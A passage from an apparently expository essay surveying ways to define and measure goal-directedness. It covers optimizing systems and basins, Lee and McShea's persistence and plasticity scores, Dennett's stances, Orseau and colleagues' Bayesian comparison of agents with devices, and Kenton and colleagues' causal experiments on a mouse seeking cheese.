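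Perturbing a system partway through its run can reveal differences that varying its starting position misses, because in practice the analyst's description of the system's state is incomplete. If the description were complete, a perturbed system would just be one starting from a different state, which she could have tested directly. Suppose a second cart looks around once, calculates a route to the lamp, and then follows it without looking again. It reaches the lamp from every corner of the room, just as the first cart does. But if someone shoves it sideways halfway along, it misses the lamp by the distance it was shoved. The shove leaves the cart in a position that doesn't match the route in its memory, a combination that never occurred at the start.

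*Recording the end states.* The observer has to decide when a run is over. Von Bertalanffy describes open systems that make a "false start", moving away from their steady state before they approach it, and others that overshoot it. Ending either kind of run too early would give the wrong target set. Some systems repeat a cycle instead of coming to rest, and their target set is the whole cycle.

Whether she finds convergence also depends on which features she records. Balls bouncing around a billiard table all end up with a speed of zero, whatever anyone does to them on the way, so the table converges in speed. Moving one ball does change where they all come to rest, and Flint concludes from this that the table is not an optimizing system. But Flint's further claim that the table has no robust dimensions at all is too strong.

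### How much narrowing?

The last step is to compare the sizes. Suppose the experimenter divides the floor into squares and finds 1,000 from which the cart reaches the lamp, and it always stops in one of 10 squares around it. If she gives every starting square equal weight, the narrowing is

$$\log_2\frac{1000}{10} = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Each halving of the possible squares is 1 bit of narrowing, so ending in half of them is 1 bit and ending in a quarter is 2. If the cart could stop in any of the 1,000 squares, the narrowing would be zero. She doesn't count starting squares from which the cart never reaches the lamp, because they are outside the basin. The number of bits also depends on how she divides the floor into squares.

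Flint does not assign a number of bits, but the definition requires comparing the sizes of the basin and the target set. Filan also raises the puzzle of a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in a small part of the space they could otherwise occupy. Flint replies that the basin and the target set are the same in this case, since both are the arrangements with the water inside. A molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Because the two sets are the same size, the narrowing is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

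Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure of *optimization power* that can give the same number for a different reason. It starts from an agent's preferences. One ranks all the possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and calculates

$$\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}.$$

If there are 1,000 possible final squares and the cart stops in the tenth best, the score is again about 6.6 bits. But this score describes a single outcome, and it would be the same if the experimenter had carried the cart there or if it had rolled there by luck. Flint's definition requires many runs, because it depends on whether the system would still have arrived from a different starting point or after a disturbance.

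Yudkowsky's measure also needs the ranking in advance. A cart beside the lamp scores highly if we rank squares nearer the lamp higher, but scores almost nothing if we rank farther squares higher, because nearly every square is then at least as good as the actual one. So we can use the measure to judge how well an outcome serves a proposed goal, but not to decide which goal to propose. Measuring how much a basin narrows requires no ranking, so it is better suited to discovering a candidate goal.

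Neither calculation accounts for how easily a system would reach the target by chance. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* describes a measure that does. It averages whether the system reaches the goal over starting states, then subtracts a term for the goal's "triviality", which depends on how readily random actions would reach it.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball placed in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and returns there after a push. If we divide the inside of the bowl into 1,000 patches of equal size and the ball always stops on the same one, the narrowing is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, which is more than for the cart. Yet hardly anyone thinks the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom. Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth.

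Engineers and physicists routinely prove that mechanical systems are stable, meaning they return to a state after a small disturbance. Patrick Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, likens such results to arguments about persistence in biology. He also recalls that one can correctly state classical mechanics in teleological language. Light, for instance, travels between two points as if it were choosing the quickest path.

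Nagel answered the ball example by requiring that the variables that keep a goal-directed system on course be independent of one another. At any moment, the value of one must be compatible with any value of the others within their normal range. The ball fails this test because its displacement from the bottom determines the slope, which determines the force pulling it back. For a torpedo, the laws of physics allow any rudder angle together with any direction of the target. The two match only because of the way engineers connected them.

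This does identify a separate mechanism for making corrections, which the torpedo has and the ball lacks. But whether a system passes depends on which variables the analyst picks. A ball five centimetres from the bottom can be moving in either direction at any of a range of speeds, so its position and velocity are independent. After a push, its velocity changes in just the way that brings it back, so the ball passes if the analyst picks position and velocity as the variables.

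Nagel could answer that the restoring force controls the ball and velocity doesn't. But by the same standard, the sound reaching the torpedo's sensors determines the angle of its rudder, given how its circuits work, just as the slope of the bowl determines the force on the ball. Rewiring the torpedo can make the same sound turn the rudder the other way, and turning the bowl upside down makes a ball at the same displacement roll outward. Independence separates the two cases only if we treat the wiring as something that could have been different and the shape of the bowl as fixed. There may be good reasons to do so, but they depend on knowledge of circuits and bowls that someone who observes only outcomes doesn't have.

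Nagel's account also has trouble with some real goals. Lee and McShea cite Douglas Ehring's objection that it can't handle impossible goals, because it requires the system to be able to find a combination of adjustments that achieves the goal. Someone searching for the philosopher's stone has a goal, but no combination of adjustments will achieve it.

### Accepting the ball

Flint takes the opposite approach and counts the ball as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The ball recovers from changes to its position and speed but not from much else. It stops if it meets a barrier, and it may not roll at all if someone reshapes it into a cube. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of perturbation. Flint concludes that there is a continuous scale from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot.

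This seems to describe the difference better than the number of bits, which may be the same with and without the robot. But Flint also points out that the robot introduces new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in its memory could disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Since the robot does better against barriers but worse against damaged memory, the analyst has to decide which perturbations matter, and how much, before calling it more robust overall.

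Flint suggests that the robot and the bowl also differ in *retargetability*. A microscopic change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, just as reliably, but no microscopic change to the bowl would have that effect. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all of its cells at once. Retargetability is useful evidence that part of a system sets the target, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal. For example, a small lever on a marble run can determine whether every marble goes to the left cup or the right one.

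Other researchers also count a ball rolling into a valley as an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, an outline of research problems, treats attractors as "boring" optimizers and agents as the interesting cases. Dovetail, a group that studies the foundations of agency, says that agents, unlike the ball, are "trying" to make the relevant changes. That is surely what people have in mind when they object to counting the ball, but it doesn't explain "trying", and the hope was to find goals without assuming it.

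### Heat and disorder

A closed system can also show equifinality, contrary to von Bertalanffy's contrast between closed and open systems. If one end of an insulated metal bar is hot, the heat spreads until the temperature is even. The final temperature depends on the total amount of heat, but not on where the heat was at the start. Moving some of it from one end to the other halfway through doesn't change the result.

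Flint discusses a larger version of this case, the tendency of the whole universe toward maximum disorder. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set contains nearly the whole basin. For example, suppose 100 packets of energy can each be in the left or right half of a bar. About 96 per cent of the individual arrangements have between 40 and 60 packets on the left, so ending in this group narrows the possibilities by only about 0.05 bits.

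The same reply works for death. A body's atoms can be arranged as a corpse, or as dust, in vastly more ways than as a living body, so an organism that dies has not moved into a smaller set. Flint also allows for eventual decay by asking only whether a system tends toward its target up to some time $T$, so a tree can count as growing toward its full size even though it will one day rot. Someone has to choose $T$, though, and for a tree a century and a millennium would give very different answers.

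Requiring a small target set, though, misses goals that many outcomes satisfy. A vandal who wants a library in disorder will be satisfied with almost any arrangement of the books. If the librarian reshelves them, the vandal comes back and pulls them down again. He clearly has a goal, and his persistence is evidence of it, but the goal rules out so few arrangements that the narrowing in bits is close to zero.

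### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The biologist Daniel McShea has revived Nagel's two conditions but doesn't try to turn them into a definition. He proposes that goal-directed systems share a structure in which something moves within a larger *field* that directs it. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around its food. For a person feeling for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. The field is present wherever the bacterium drifts, so it can redirect the bacterium after an error. This explains how persistence and plasticity arise, but it doesn't obviously exclude the ball, since gravity and the slope of the bowl direct it.

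With Jong Gwan Lee, McShea turned both conditions into numbers. Persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R},$$

where $N$ is the number of moves, $G$ is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and $R$ is the proportion that would do so by chance. $R$ matters because surroundings can push a system toward a goal. A bacterium at the edge of a dish can only move inward, whether or not it is attracted to the food at the centre. $P$ is 0 for random movement and 1 when every move is toward the goal.

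Plasticity is $Q = 1/S$, where $S$ is the slope of the best-fitting line when the length of the path to the goal is plotted against the starting distance. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1, so $Q = 1$. Nagel had asked only whether a system reaches its goal from various starting points, but Lee and McShea point out that without boundaries, even a random walk in one or two dimensions eventually reaches the goal from anywhere.

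They applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel with a gradient of a chemical that attracts them. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 recorded moves (52.3 per cent) were toward the higher concentration. Chance would give 50 per cent, so $P$ is about 0.045. A very slight bias can therefore carry a population toward its food, and an observer who watched one bacterium for a few seconds would probably see only random movement.

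The other demonstration had 40 runs, in which a person moved one finger over a metal plate to find a hidden heat source. When the finger was between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves were good, against 38 per cent expected by chance, which gives $P \approx 0.44$. The person's plasticity was only 0.18, because they searched widely before the finger came close enough to feel the heat. The bacteria scored between 0.50 and 0.71. Lee and McShea warn against reading this as a comparison of the two species, since the tasks were so different.

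The ball can score higher on $P$ and $Q$ than the person and the bacteria. If the bowl is coated with syrup, the ball creeps straight down without overshooting. Every move is then toward the bottom and every path is as short as possible, so both $P$ and $Q$ equal 1. This does not contradict Lee and McShea, who say explicitly that the scores cannot decide whether a system is goal-directed. They designed the scores for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

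The measures also require the experimenter to know where the goal is. For the bacteria, Lee and McShea treated an arbitrary line across the channel at position 300 as the goal, which gave a plasticity of 0.71. When they moved the line to position 100, further up the same gradient, the plasticity calculated from the same recordings fell to 0.50.

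## When does a goal explain behaviour better than a mechanical rule does?

The path of a ball creeping down a syrup-coated bowl follows from gravity and the slope. The ball behaves exactly as if it were trying to reach the bottom, but supposing that it is doesn't help anyone predict its path. This suggests another test for a goal, which is whether an observer predicts a system's behaviour better by supposing that it pursues an outcome than by describing how it reacts to its surroundings.

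### Dennett's stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A player who takes the *physical stance* works out the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. A player who takes the *design stance* assumes that the computer works as designed and follows its program. A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational agent that has information about the board and the goal of winning, and predicts that it will make the best move. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess computers of the time, because even their designers could no longer predict their moves from their programs.

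Successful prediction isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines treating a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because treating it as an agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance, adds no predictive power.

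Dennett argues that an observer is free to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires or not, but that how well this "intentional stance" works is an objective fact. He discusses an objection from Robert Nozick that seems to make goals depend on how much the observer knows. Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people from physics alone. They could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, so they would have no need to credit him with beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern, because indefinitely many other movements, by this broker or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This convergence of different movements on the same outcome is called equifinality.

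### Turning the stances into probabilities

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison of stances into a calculation. They set aside the design stance and compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. Describing it as an agent means giving a utility function and working out which actions would serve it.

Examples from Dennett illustrate the difference between explaining behaviour by a goal and explaining it by a mechanical rule. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical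 description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system that only reacts to the current position may still be much easier to describe as an agent.

An observer doesn't know in advance which rule a device would follow, so Orseau and colleagues average over many rules. Let $x$ be the system's observations and $y$ the actions it took. Each rule $d$ gives the actions some probability $d(y \mid x)$, and has a weight $w_d$ for how plausible it was beforehand. The mixture of devices is

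$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x).$$

The mixture of agents contains one agent for each candidate utility function $u$:

$$M_g = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the decision rule of an agent that pursues $u$ imperfectly. At each step, it takes a best action for $u$ with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, choosing among ties with equal probability. With probability $\varepsilon$, it takes one of the other actions at random. The observer doesn't know the error rate $\varepsilon$ either, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. If she allowed no errors, a single wrong action would rule out a goal.

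Before seeing any behaviour, she gives devices and agents a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}, \qquad P(u \mid x, y) = \frac{w_u\,\pi_u(y \mid x)}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The first formula gives the probability that the system is an agent, and the second gives the probability that it is an agent with the particular goal $u$. She can calculate both from a single run, even one that ends before the system reaches any goal.

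### A walk toward the red balloon

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. The grid has four balloons in fixed positions (red, green, blue and magenta), and each of the four candidate goals is to reach a different balloon. A device responds only to what is in the square ahead and to its own last move. The square can be empty, a wall or any of the four balloons, and the last move can be in any of four directions, so there are $6 \times 4 = 24$ contexts. In each context, a device has some probability of making each of the four moves.

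Suppose the triangle moves right across open floor for $T$ steps. At every step, moving right is the single best action for reaching the red balloon and is not a best action for reaching any other. An agent that pursues the red balloon with error rate $\varepsilon$ would do this with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, which averages to $1/(T+1)$. The red balloon's weight is one quarter. If we ignore the tiny contribution from the other goals,

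$$M_g = \frac{1}{4(T+1)}.$$

For a device, every step happens in the same context: empty square ahead, last move to the right. Orseau and colleagues treat all possible sets of probabilities for the four moves as equally plausible, and averaging over them gives

$$M_d = \frac{3!\;T!}{(T+3)!} = \frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}.$$

The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore

$$\frac{M_g}{M_d} = \frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{24}.$$

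After 6 steps, the path has a probability of 1/28 if an agent produced it and 1/84 if a device did, so the odds are 3 to 1 for an agent. After 20 steps, the odds are about 21 to 1.

This result is strange because "keep moving right" is about as simple as a rule can be. The devices do badly because their mixture includes many rules like "move right half the time and up half the time", which the path soon makes implausible, whereas the agents differ only in their goal and error rate. The analyst could restrict the devices similarly, giving each one favoured move per context and a single error rate. A quarter of these devices would favour moving right on open floor, so $M_d$ would also be about $1/(4(T+1))$, and the odds would stay near 1 to 1 however far the triangle walks.

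A goal explains the triangle's behaviour better than one of these devices does only when the triangle has to do different things in different contexts. A device's favoured move is set separately for each context, with a one in four chance of being right each time, whereas a single goal determines the best move in all of them. If the triangle moves perfectly through $C$ contexts, the odds that it is an agent rather than a device are roughly $4^{C-1}$ to 1, or 64 to 1 for four contexts. The variety of situations therefore matters more than the number of steps, which is a good reason to vary a system's starting point and put obstacles in its way.

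### Circles, walls and wrong turns

Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle along several paths and calculated how well each mixture predicted them. They report the *negative log likelihood*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a mixture gives to the whole path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 means one mixture gives the path ten times the probability the other does. The odds in the last column are calculated from this gap.

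| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching goals partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
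| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The circling path had 25 steps. Guessing each step at random would score $25 \ln 4 \approx 34.7$, which is better than the agents' 37.48. Assuming that the triangle wants a balloon therefore predicts this path worse than random guessing does.

The 66-step path took nearly twice as long as necessary, yet the odds favour an agent more strongly than they do for the direct path. A step in the wrong direction takes one extra step to undo, so if the triangle never bumped into a wall, its 30 wasted steps mean it made 15 mistakes and took the other 51 steps in a right direction. The longer path also gives the observer more evidence. This answers part of the worry about competence, since a clumsy system can still show its goal clearly.

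The wall-following triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and a simple rule about turning predicts its path very well. An onlooker might also say that it wanted to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues did not include that goal in their analysis. The posterior probabilities they print for this path imply much lower odds, but they don't match the likelihoods.

For the path with two goals, Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to switch goals at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, so switches become less likely as the run goes on. Without switching, the agents' score is 92.14, because the path is a very poor route to any single balloon. The odds then favour a device by about a trillion to 1, instead of favouring an agent by 700 trillion to 1. The triangle's behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the reversal comes only from the analyst's assumption about whether agents can switch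 goals.

They also tracked the probability of each goal during this run. Early on, they could rule out the magenta balloon, but as the triangle entered a corridor they could not tell which of the other three it was heading for. When it later turned back, its new target was uncertain until it passed the entrance to the middle corridor. An outcome-based method has to wait for the triangle to arrive, and would miss a target the triangle gave up on.

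Both mixtures predict the 100 random moves worse than random guessing, which would score $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$. The 12 to 1 odds for a device mean only that the devices predicted slightly less badly, because the calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures must explain the path. An observer who wants to know whether a goal predicts anything should compare it with chance, as MacDermott and colleagues later did with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

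### What the analyst supplies

An analyst has to list the candidate goals before she starts. If she lists $N$ goals and gives each the same weight, the odds in the walk toward the red balloon become

$$\frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{6N}.$$

With 400 candidate goals, only one of which fits, the odds after 20 perfect steps are about 5 to 1 in favour of a device. A long list makes each goal less plausible at the start, but a short list may leave out the right one, as it would for a triangle whose goal really was to avoid walls. Searching for convergent outcomes could help, since the target sets it finds are natural candidates for the list.

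She also chooses what devices can respond to. In the grid world, a device reacts to one square and remembers one move, while Orseau and colleagues work out the agents' best actions from a complete map. So when the agent models predict the triangle's path better than the device models do, it may be because the triangle has a goal, or because it responds to something these devices can't detect. A device that could detect what is three squares ahead might predict some of the same paths without any goal.

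The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. An observer who initially thought devices were 100 times as likely as agents would still favour a device by about 5 to 1 after the 20 steps.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a less hand-picked alternative that includes every rule a computer could follow. A rule whose program is $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth. But some of these programs are planners, which take a goal and work out the best action. Every agent therefore also appears among the devices, as a program that is longer because it includes a planner. If the planner takes $k$ bits, the odds for an agent can't rise above about $2^k$ to 1, however long the observer watches.

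One could also penalise programs for running slowly. Devices that contain a planner would then lose most of their weight, but agent descriptions wouldn't be penalised for the time their planning takes. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a utility function of length $\ell$ a weight such as $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. For a 10-bit utility function, this lowers the weight from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. They offer this only as an example, and an analyst couldn't work out how large the correction should be by watching the system.

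Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which takes into account the observer's biases and background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly say that goal-directedness in general indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. But the answer isn't arbitrary, because two analysts who agree on the goals, the devices and the weights must get the same number from the same run. Dennett took a similar view of stances, which he thought observers were free to choose, though they couldn't decide whether a stance succeeded. For the circling triangle, the odds are 290 million to 1, so a modest change in the weights wouldn't overturn them.

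### Simple choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues raise two problems for this approach. They understand it as a claim about compression: a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly in terms of a goal. But if a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress. "It turns left" is already as short as any description that mentions a goal.

Suppose the cart can only turn left toward a lamp or right toward a heater, and these are the two candidate goals. If it turns left on $T$ runs in a row, $M_d$ and $M_g$ both equal $1/(T+1)$. The odds are therefore 1 to 1 for every $T$, even if the cart is pursuing the lamp.

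The other problem is accidental optimality. Kenton and colleagues argue that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake their pipe-blocking rock for an agent. Orseau and colleagues' method may not make this mistake, because "it stays where it is" is a very short rule, and the rock may be no better a candidate for agency than Dennett's lectern.

The objection is stronger against the triangle on its way to the red balloon. Suppose its steering is jammed so that it can only move right, and it happens to start in line with the balloon. After 20 steps, the odds that it is an agent are still 21 to 1. An experimenter could expose the accident by starting the triangle in another row and including that run in the calculation, but the formulas don't require her to do this. Kenton and colleagues build the experiment into their definition, counting a system as an agent if it would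 adapt its decision rule when its actions influenced the world differently.

### Agents with false beliefs

In the grid world, an agent heads for where the balloon really is. A triangle that headed for where the balloon used to be would score poorly, although a person who did the same would clearly have a goal and a false belief. More generally, we can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour without knowing what they believe, or infer what they believe without knowing what they want.

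In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether we can read each internal state of a machine as a set of beliefs about a hidden state. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent earns rewards that depend on this state, which it can't see directly. For the reading to hold, the machine's new internal state after each input must stand for the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give, and its output must always be the best action given those beliefs.

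Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so that on this reading the machine is certain of state 2. It takes action 1, which leads to either state with equal probability. It then receives an input that has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 should now be

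$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac15}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac15 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac35} = \frac14,$$

and the machine's own rule does change its number from 0 to 0.25.

The hidden state need not exist outside the interpretation, so a machine can count as an agent even if all of its beliefs are false. An analyst also doesn't have to compare the interpretation with a mixture of devices. But she has to know how the machine works inside, not just what outcomes it produces. Under the interpretation, the machine must also update its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference and act optimally, and Biehl and Virgo don't claim that these conditions are realistic for living things.

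McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that a theorist knows how a system would outwardly respond to any sequence of inputs, not just what it did on one run. She then imagines a *teleo-environment*, which combines the world the system supposedly believes it is in with a signal for success. She may attribute this teleo-environment to the system if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once.

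They combine beliefs and goals in this way because the two can be hard to separate. Suppose a system needs only one success. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to place X, where action A would bring a second success. If the first step fails, it goes to place Y, where action B would bring its first. The system can't tell which place it is in, so it should always take action B, because in X it has already met its goal and its choice makes no difference. An observer who didn't know that it needs only one success might conclude that it believed it was in Y, although it is in X nine times out of ten.

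But a theorist who may choose both the beliefs and the goal can fit them to any system. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. They also prove that if a system's behaviour is deterministic, some teleo-environment makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The theorist can construct such a teleo-environment for a rock as well as for a person, by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

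McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because fitting some goal can't distinguish agents from non-agents. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they add that Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start, and question whether it is possible in principle to tell the two apart in this way.

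The theorem doesn't refute the calculation, because Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal that was plausible beforehand predicts better than a rule does, not merely whether some goal fits. The trivial goal has to include the system's entire behaviour, so it takes at least as long to state as the rule, and an analyst who gives longer descriptions less weight will see no advantage in it. The theorem does show that she needs such weights. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks them and provides no way to judge one attribution better or more natural than another.

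Whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanical rule may depend on the limits on what a system can remember or compute. One example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a classic problem about making decisions without memory. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions to get home, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he leaves the road too early, and if he never turns, he misses the exit. His best policy is to turn with probability one half at each junction, which gets him home a quarter of the time. Someone watching him would see choices as random as coin tosses, even though he is pursuing his goal as well as his memory allows.

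## Does the system change its behaviour when its actions would have different effects?

The absent-minded driver would behave differently if the roads were different. If the first junction led to his home instead of the second, his best policy would be to turn every time. Once he learned of the change, he would have no reason to keep choosing at random. This switch is hard to explain without supposing that he is trying to get home.

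Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its decision rule, or policy, if its actions had different effects. They turn this definition into a series of experiments that sort a system's variables into decisions, goals and everything else. The experiments don't require a list of candidate utility functions or any starting probabilities. An experimenter can also use them to test the cart that can only turn left toward a lamp or right toward a heater, where comparing agents with devices left the odds at 1 to 1. She swaps the lamp and the heater, gives the cart time to detect the change, and sees whether it starts turning right.

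### Graphs of causes and choices

In a *causal graph*, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly affects the second. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr Jones, who has a lawn sprinkler. An arrow runs from the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass, because turning on the sprinkler makes the grass greener, but painting the grass green doesn't turn on the sprinkler.

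A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that also shows who makes each choice and for what purpose. A *decision node* stands for a choice, a *utility node* for something the chooser tries to maximise, and a *chance node* for any other variable. Arrows into a decision node show what the chooser knows when choosing. Modellers often draw these diagrams by assuming from the start which parts of the system are agents, but Kenton and colleagues wanted to derive the diagram from experiments.

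Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

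We can't tell from these two arrows whether the mouse is after the cheese. A wind-up toy that always headed right would have the same arrows, since its direction also affects where it ends up and whether it reaches the cheese. To distinguish the mouse from the toy, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its direct causes.

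| Ordinary variable | What it records | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Whether the mouse chooses left or right | The mouse's decision rule |
| $X$ | Where the mouse ends up | $p$, the chance that it ends up where it chose |
| $U$ | Whether it gets the cheese | $q$, the chance that the cheese is on the right |

Mechanism variables can affect one another. If changing $q$ leads the mouse to adopt a different decision rule, the graph has an arrow from $q$ to the decision rule. The toy heads right whatever $q$ is, so its graph has no such arrow.

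### Changes the mouse can learn about

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left. Its chance of success is therefore

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and its chance if it chooses left is 0.30. Changing $p$ or $q$ can reverse this.

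| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Either |

When $p$ is 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse to the opposite side, so a mouse that wants to reach cheese on the right should choose left. If the cheese has also moved to the left, the two changes cancel out and the mouse should choose right again. A mouse that always chose the cheese's side would be wrong in both cases.

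Some changes are uninformative. If the experimenter lowers $q$ only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right may be pursuing the cheese.

The mouse can adapt only to changes it has a chance to learn about. Suppose the experimenter puts it in the grid repeatedly, and it learns from earlier rounds but gets no clue about the current one. If she sets $q$ to 0.1 for every later round, the mouse will start finding cheese on the left and should change its decision rule. If she leaves $q$ alone and secretly moves the cheese in a single round, the mouse will go right as usual. This doesn't count against its having the goal, because it couldn't have known about the move.

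Setting $q$ for every round is an intervention on a mechanism variable, while moving the cheese once is an intervention on an ordinary variable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed the general framework for such interventions with several agents. An intervention is *pre-policy* if it happens before the agents settle on their decision rules and *post-policy* if it happens afterwards. This gives the experimenter a way to deal with false beliefs, which complicated the comparison of agents with devices. She doesn't have to know what the mouse believes if she waits until it has had time to learn about the change.

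When there are several agents, some may know about a change that others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to such cases. In one example, a firm can see whether job applicants went to university but not whether they work hard. If university becomes much easier and only the applicants know, more lazy applicants might enrol while the firm still treats a degree as a sign of hard work. An experimenter who saw the firm keep its hiring rule couldn't conclude that the firm doesn't care about hard work, because it might not know about the change.

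### From links to goals

The experiments come in two stages, which Kenton and colleagues call Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2. In Algorithm 1, the experimenter first finds the arrows, which show which variables directly affect which others. To test whether one variable directly affects another, she holds all the remaining variables fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the second changes. She repeats this in both directions for every pair of variables, including the mechanism variables.

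Even the mouse example takes a lot of work. Its three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables make 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, she has to try many settings of the other four variables, because a response may appear only at some of them. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, for example, the mouse's choice makes no difference to where it ends up, so she would see no response to $q$. To measure a decision rule, she also has to watch many rounds after the mouse has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient search procedures exist.

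She will find that both $p$ and $q$ affect the mouse's decision rule, but she still won't know the mouse's goal. It might care about the cheese, or it might like one of the squares for some other reason.

To settle this, she looks for *terminal edges*, arrows which show that a decision rule responds to a variable for that variable's own sake. An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule is terminal if it meets two conditions:

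- The decision rule still responds after she stops the variable from affecting anything else.
- The decision rule no longer responds after she stops the decision from affecting anything.

To test the arrow from $p$, which concerns the mouse's position, the experimenter stops position from affecting the cheese by setting $q$ to 0.5. The mouse then has an even chance of cheese wherever it ends up, so if it cares only about cheese, it has no reason to respond to $p$. The arrow therefore isn't terminal, and position is a means of getting cheese. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its warmth would still choose left when $p$ was 0.25, in order to slip to the right.

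The next arrow comes from $q$, which concerns the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there are no effects to cut off, and the mouse still responds to $q$. The experimenter then sets $p$ to 0.5, so that the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. Going left or right is now equally good wherever the cheese tends to be, so the mouse stops responding to $q$. The arrow meets both conditions, so it is terminal.

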